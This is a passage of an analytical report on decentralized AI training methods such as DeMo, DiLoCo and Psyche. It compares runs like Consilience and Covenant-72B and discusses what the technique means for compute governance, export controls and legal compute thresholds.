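| AdamW | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo (better of two settings) | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo (better of two settings) | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |

Peng and colleagues had found that DeMo beat DiLoCo. The later result doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs, because they compared the methods at similar compression, while in the later test DiLoCo sent more than three times as much data as DeMo. Each team also had an interest in its own method. But both found that DeMo trailed AdamW, so the evidence for that is fairly good.

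SparseLoCo is based mainly on DiLoCo, but it also draws on DeMo. Its workers train alone for many steps, as in DiLoCo, and then send only the largest changes. Sarfi and colleagues credit DeMo as one of two inspirations for choosing the largest values within small blocks. They use the same 64 × 64 blocks for most of the model but leave out DeMo's cosine transform. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes SparseLoCo simply as an extension of DiLoCo.

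### Psyche and what the blockchain does

Psyche is the network that Nous Research built to run DisTrO. A program on Solana, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), coordinates each run. It keeps the list of participants, starts and ends each phase, and supplies the random numbers used to assign training data and choose who checks that others are taking part. The training updates travel directly between participants' machines, and the model never passes through the blockchain. Solana therefore replaces a central scheduling server, and scheduling is a small part of the work in a training run.

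The blockchain cannot verify that a participant trained honestly. Even honest participants' machines rarely produce identical results, because tiny rounding differences accumulate, so any check must allow some variation. A strict check would expel honest participants, while a loose one would let an attacker steer the model a little at a time. When Nous Research introduced Psyche, it called a practical solution an open problem. No central server ran the training on the test network, but the company admitted only computers from an approved list.

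### The 15B run and Consilience

In December 2024 Nous Research demonstrated DisTrO publicly by training a 15-billion-parameter model for more than 11,000 steps. The computers came from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. The company reported that data centers could join partway through and that a single node's failure did not affect the run. The run was good evidence of reliability, but the participants were professional suppliers of computing power.

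Nous Research followed this in 2025 with Consilience, a much more ambitious run that was meant to pre-train a 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. The published checkpoint had been trained on 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company explained the end of the run as a move "from provability to performance". It had shown that it could train at this size over the internet, and now wanted to make better models.

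Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, later tested the checkpoint alongside other models. INTELLECT-1 is a 2024 model from the American company Prime Intellect, and Covenant-72B came from Covenant AI, the company behind SparseLoCo. K2 is a model from the research group LLM360 (it has no connection with Kimi K2). The FLOP figures are the usual estimates from parameters and tokens:

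| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience | Internet, approved participants | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved participants | 10B | 1T | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2 | Centralized | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
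| Llama 2 7B | Centralized | 7B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Centralized | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

On MMLU, Consilience did no better than guessing among the four possible answers to each question. It scored below Llama 2 7B on all seven benchmarks in the comparison, although its training took more than three times as much computation. INTELLECT-1 also beat it on all seven, with about a fifth of Consilience's training computation.

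DeMo may not be the cause of Consilience's weak results. Nous Research chose broad data, including many languages and a lot of code, and said it was not trying to win benchmarks. It also left out the usual final stage of training on higher-quality data. Covenant AI included such a stage, and more than a quarter of the text in that stage was instructions. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the training method, but Consilience provides no evidence that Nous Research's method matches centralized pre-training.

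Covenant-72B used slightly less computation than K2 and scored higher on three of the seven benchmarks. Participants did not need permission to join, but each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so few individuals could have taken part. A validator tested whether each contribution reduced the model's errors on a small sample of text, and used the results to decide which contributions to include. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 17 in each round. They spent about 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

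Nous Research contributed indirectly to this success. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM, a web corpus whose filter was trained partly on the company's OpenHermes data.

### Hermes 4.3, trained twice

Nous Research's best-known evidence for Psyche is Hermes 4.3. The company post-trained ByteDance's Seed 36B base model twice, once centrally and once on Psyche. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of benchmarks. The Psyche run averaged 144,000 tokens per second across 24 nodes, and the nodes did all their communication while computing, so the company considers the run as fast as centralized training.

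This is a more useful comparison than Consilience because both versions had the same base model and followed the same recipe. Nous Research also published both models and their test answers, but it trained only one model each way. Even runs of the same method differ somewhat by chance, so a single pair cannot establish that Psyche produces better models. The two runs also used different optimizers and divided the model among chips differently. The result suggests that Psyche did no serious damage to quality, which is itself a respectable outcome.

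This result provides little evidence about decentralized pre-training, because ByteDance had already pre-trained the model in a far larger centralized run. At 144,000 tokens per second, pre-training Consilience, a model of similar size, on the planned 20 trillion tokens would have taken 4.4 years.

The announcement says the 24 nodes were in data centers but doesn't name their owners. Based on what Nous Research has disclosed, Hermes 4.3 is a convincing example of training across several sites, but there is no evidence that independent members of the public contributed to it.

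### The gap in scale

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs, including Consilience, had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Arcee AI, a small American lab with centralized training, used more than four times as much computation as Consilience to train Trinity Large. According to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

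Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. So far, decentralized training has not kept up this pace. Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience, whose last checkpoint dates from August 2025. Sarfi and colleagues still described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind in a July 2026 revision of their paper. By then, 20-fold annual growth would have produced a run with about 16 times the computation of Consilience. With so few runs, the trend is uneven, and one large project could change this assessment.

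The most open of the recent runs was also one of the smallest, using about a ninth of Consilience's computation. From May to June 2026, Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens with 330 contributed nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only one section of the model, so participants didn't need enough memory for all of it. Avraham and colleagues report that the model's training loss closely followed that of a centralized run, and that the network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized system with H100 chips. Pluralis still ran the first and last sections itself and controlled who could join.

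Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than gathering enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

Long argues that payment can attract far more hardware than goodwill, and points to Bitcoin miners, whose machines drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the money invested in Bitcoin's equipment could pay for a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train a frontier model in 2025. But miners can immediately sell the currency they earn. People who help train a model would need to believe that it will earn money later, and it would have to compete with better models from centralized labs. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects probably won't reach the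 frontier this decade, which seems right.

Decentralized training falls short most clearly in the capability of the finished models. Covenant-72B, the best base model trained over the internet in the comparison, is roughly level with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

### Psyche in 2026 and the turn toward agents

After Consilience, Nous Research used Psyche to compare mixtures of training data for a future base model. The Psyche Foundation's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed a series of these experiments in late 2025, all with models of about 4 billion parameters. The experiments have not yet led to a competitive base model.

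There is little public sign of major training on Psyche in 2026. In July, Hermes 4.3 was the only model on Nous Research's release list described as trained on the network. In May, the newest Psyche thread on the front page of the company's forum dated from October 2025. A quiet forum is weak evidence, and smaller experiments may well have continued. But Hermes Agent headed the release list, and Dina reports that the company's latest funding is for that agent.

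Prime Intellect has also moved away from decentralized pre-training. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 nodes to post-train an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most of this work is generating attempts, which scattered computers can do without constantly exchanging updates. In INTELLECT-2, generating attempts took four times as much computation as training the model. But Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

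## What decentralized training changes in arguments about compute concentration and governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or controlling the chips and data centers used to train it. Its supporters focus on chips because data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, whereas a large training run needs physical equipment that is hard to hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes computing power as detectable (big runs draw a lot of electricity), excludable (governments can restrict sales of advanced chips) and quantifiable (engineers can count FLOP). The argument runs as follows:

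1. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips.
2. Those chips have to sit in a few large sites with very fast connections.
3. Such sites are easy to see, and few companies own them.
4. Governments can therefore oversee frontier AI by watching those sites and companies, and by controlling who gets the chips.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes its own training method, presents decentralized training as a direct way to address this bottleneck. So far, decentralized training has undercut only part of the argument.

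### Chips, sites and owners

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, stress that decentralized training methods like DeMo and Google DeepMind's DiLoCo change how developers can use computing power, but not how much they need. If anything, developers need more chips, since most of these methods lose some efficiency.

The need for a single giant site has weakened most, mainly because of the largest companies. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among models trained across several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. It would carry full, uncompressed updates, so a rich company could do this without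 anything Nous Research invented. But each site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, enough to make it conspicuous.

The argument based on concentrated ownership has held up much better. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across many locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already record what their customers use. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, with less than 2% of it at any one site. The chips are already spread across many sites, and oversight is manageable because they have few owners.

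Only training by many independent owners would make that list long. The largest active network of this kind that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, had about one three-hundredth the computing speed of a leading data center. Transformer says its reassuring conclusion might not last, mainly because of the shift toward reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread over many machines.

### The risks and benefits that Kryś and colleagues identify

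Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which no central body coordinates. Much of the policy debate conflates the two. Distributed training probably strengthens the biggest companies, because it lets them get around local limits on electricity. Decentralized training creates most of the harder problems for governments.

In both cases, a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that no single provider has reason to report it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the splitting of bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. It is difficult to detect unless providers share information, and Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly.

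Kryś and colleagues also expect decentralized training to help spread advanced capabilities, especially if the companies that now publish open-weight models stop doing so. How much this matters depends on how far behind the frontier the resulting models are. If the models are far behind and defenses improve in the meantime, they think governments may not need to intervene.

Their most distinctive worry is that a decentralized network would be hard to shut down. Anyone who wants to run a dangerous open-weight model on a large scale still needs a data center, and a government can go to its owner. A network whose participants coordinate everything among themselves would have no such owner. Long, of Pluralis Research, also acknowledges this "no off-switch" problem. It doesn't yet apply to Psyche, because Nous Research decided who could join the test network and ended the Consilience run itself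 when its priorities changed.

Export controls remain useful in this analysis because the leaders in AI will still need enormous numbers of chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest extending the controls to memory speed and to the networking equipment inside each machine, which still matter when links between sites are slow. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers evasion a serious problem for regulators and calls for better chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowing.

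Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall, but they grant that it has benefits. Cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few suppliers. Owners of private data, such as car sensor readings, could contribute to training without handing the data over, and countries could cooperate without sending data abroad. The last two benefits may be the most durable, because a centralized lab can't easily match them by buying more chips.

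### Which tools would still work

Ansari classifies 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rates how close each is to use. Many of the tools available today depend on large sites or cloud companies. Tools that follow individual chips would cope better with dispersed training, but most of them are less mature. The readiness ratings here are Ansari's, and the last column applies the arguments above:

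| Mechanism | Readiness | If many owners share a run |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Deployable now | Each company has records of only a part |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now, for coarse detection | Small sites are hard to pick out |
| Built-in limits on connections between chips | Speculative | Much less useful |
| Export controls | In force | Still restrict the supply of chips |
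| Chip registry and location checks | Near-term | Still work for the chips they cover |
| FLOP meters built into chips | Needs research | Still work if someone adds up the totals |

The meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari warns that if decentralized training keeps scaling, large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. The schedule is therefore tight, though a decade is a long time in this field and scaling would be hard to sustain.

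Ansari treats Milton Mueller, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, as the strongest skeptic. Mueller argues in *It's just distributed computing* that what people call AI is a general function of the world's computers, networks, data and software. Governing the computing power behind it would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he regards as unrealistic. His argument is too broad if the aim is only to oversee the largest training runs. Those runs depend on scarce chips from a handful of manufacturers, and export controls have restricted such chips without anyone policing ordinary computers. His objection becomes much stronger if capable models no longer need these chips.

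Mueller's second objection matters even if decentralized training fails. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, he argues that some governance proposals would require "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on the people proposing them. Ansari shares part of this concern, noting that officials could abuse chip registries and that a power to disable chips remotely would give a few governments leverage over everyone else.

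### Where the legal thresholds fall

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets transparency and incident-reporting duties for developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Both thresholds apply to total computation, wherever it takes place. Spreading a run over many sites therefore doesn't exempt it, but it does make the total harder to check. Checks are already weak because, as Ansari points out, regulators rely on developers' self-reported figures.

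No known decentralized pre-training run comes near either threshold. Epoch AI puts the largest runs up to December 2025 at no more than 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. At the 20-fold annual growth Epoch AI measured, such runs would pass the EU threshold in about a year, but recent growth has been much slower.

The EU also has a lower compute threshold, which some decentralized runs have crossed. Providers of all general-purpose models have baseline duties, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model able to generate text is general-purpose. Consilience and Covenant-72B are above this figure, while INTELLECT-1 is below it. For models under a free and open-source license, the remaining duties are fairly light, mainly a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

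These duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. For Consilience, that would be Nous Research, which planned the run and published the weights, rather than the owners of the machines. When several organizations build a model together, the Commission's guidelines likewise point to the coordinator, or the collaboration itself, as the provider. The provider would be hard to identify in a network with no coordinator, but Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralized training protocol.

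Compute thresholds are harder to apply to Nous Research's ordinary post-training than to its decentralized training. Meta used well over the EU's systemic-risk threshold to pre-train the base model for Hermes 4 405B, but Nous Research then changed the model's behavior with less than 1% of the computation Meta had used. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. Ansari cites research that describes such small-scale fine-tuning as too widespread for regulators to track. Finding every node on Psyche would therefore do little to help a government that was worried about Hermes.

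### Nous Research's case against concentrated power

Nous Research presents decentralized training as a way to share power over AI. Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes Nous's hope that researchers will have more freedom "without relying on a single company to manage and control the training process." LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, an announcement from a firm that helps build Psyche, describes the aim as moving control away from "a small number of centralized actors." Co-founder Karan Malhotra told Fortune (2025) that cryptocurrency technology was "really the only way" to make such a large and democratic training run possible. He acknowledged that many AI researchers distrust crypto because it leaves "a lot of room for grift."

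Co-founder Jeffrey Quesnelle has given a more specific motive for DisTrO, which is that major labs might stop releasing open models (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024, *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models*). On this view, decentralized training is insurance in case Meta and Alibaba close their models and people outside the large labs need another way to produce a base model.

The training runs so far give the argument only limited support, because commercial data centers owned most of the machines. Nous Research planned to open Psyche to anyone only after the test network. Spreading work among several suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them, but it doesn't give the public much say, because Nous Research still chose the model's design and training data. Malhotra's point about crypto is also hard to assess from these runs, since a blockchain matters most for paying and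 coordinating strangers, and Nous Research had mostly worked with partners it already trusted.

Nous Research also gets its base models and some of its money from the concentrated industry it wants to counterbalance. This doesn't make the argument wrong, since a challenger has to start with the resources available, but the company is not yet an independent source of AI power.

Open weights from centralized labs currently spread access far more than decentralized training does. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released for download, with about 80 times as much computation as Covenant AI's participants used for Covenant-72B. The best open-weight models of late 2026, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones, while Covenant-72B is years behind. If the large labs stopped publishing weights, decentralized training would at present replace only a small part of what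 people would lose.

A defender of Nous Research could fairly answer that downloading a finished model doesn't give anyone a say in how to build the next one. Pooled training could give participants that say, and it could also help institutions that are too small to compete alone. In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) consider distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier AI. They recommend faster permits and grid connections, a list of pre-approved sites and clearer rules on moving training data within the EU. A partnership of public or medium-sized data centers also suits DeMo's design better than home computers do. But large companies can use the same methods, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any improvement quickly, so better communication methods won't necessarily narrow their lead.

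### How far policy writers responded to Nous Research

The policy argument predates Nous Research's first report on DisTrO, published in August 2024. In April of that year, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered Google's DiPaCo, a method for training across poorly connected computers, in issue 367 of his newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). The headline referred to "breaking AI policy". In July, Long argued that decentralized training would challenge the emerging oligopoly of AI companies and change how people govern models.

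Clark covered DisTrO within days in *Import AI 384*, writing that it "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger." To explain why it mattered, he quoted Nous Research's statement about "breaking down barriers of centralized compute" and added no policy argument of his own.

Other writers developed the argument mainly from the work of groups other than Nous. Later in 2024, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that decentralized training would weaken both compute thresholds and rules requiring data centers to identify large customers. It credits Google DeepMind with the leading research and does not mention Nous. Its case against thresholds does not depend on decentralized training, because smaller models keep matching the abilities of older, larger ones.

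In March 2025, a study of how DiLoCo scales led Clark to suggest in Import AI (2025) that training a 70-billion-parameter model across about ten data centers could invalidate many of the tools of AI policy. He listed Nous Research's 15B run as one of the two largest decentralized runs then known. Covenant-72B has since come close to that description, but the main policy tools remain in place because the run used so little total computation. In April 2025, responding to Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, Clark argued that decentralized training would change the "political economy of superintelligence". When Nous Research raised $50 million later that month, he called both companies serious players in *Import AI 410* and took the funding as a sign that investors might speed up the technology.

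Kryś and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that Nous Research affected policy research. They name it and Prime Intellect as the most notable startups in the field, and they cite the DeMo paper and the 15B run. Nous Research received $50 million of the roughly $145 million in startup funding they counted. Epoch AI describes DeMo and includes Consilience among the largest runs. Ansari's taxonomy draws on Kryś and colleagues, but its section on decentralized training refers only to unnamed "startups" and uses INTELLECT-1 as its example.

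Nous Research made an existing policy argument more credible but did not start it. DiLoCo had already shown in 2023 that training could work with far less communication, and INTELLECT-1 was a second large demonstration at almost the same time as Nous's 15B run. Policy writers would probably have reached the same conclusions from DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1 alone.

No law or official text appears to respond to Nous Research's work. The EU adopted the AI Act before DisTrO appeared. SB 53 came later, but it sets its threshold by total computation and has no special rule for decentralized training.
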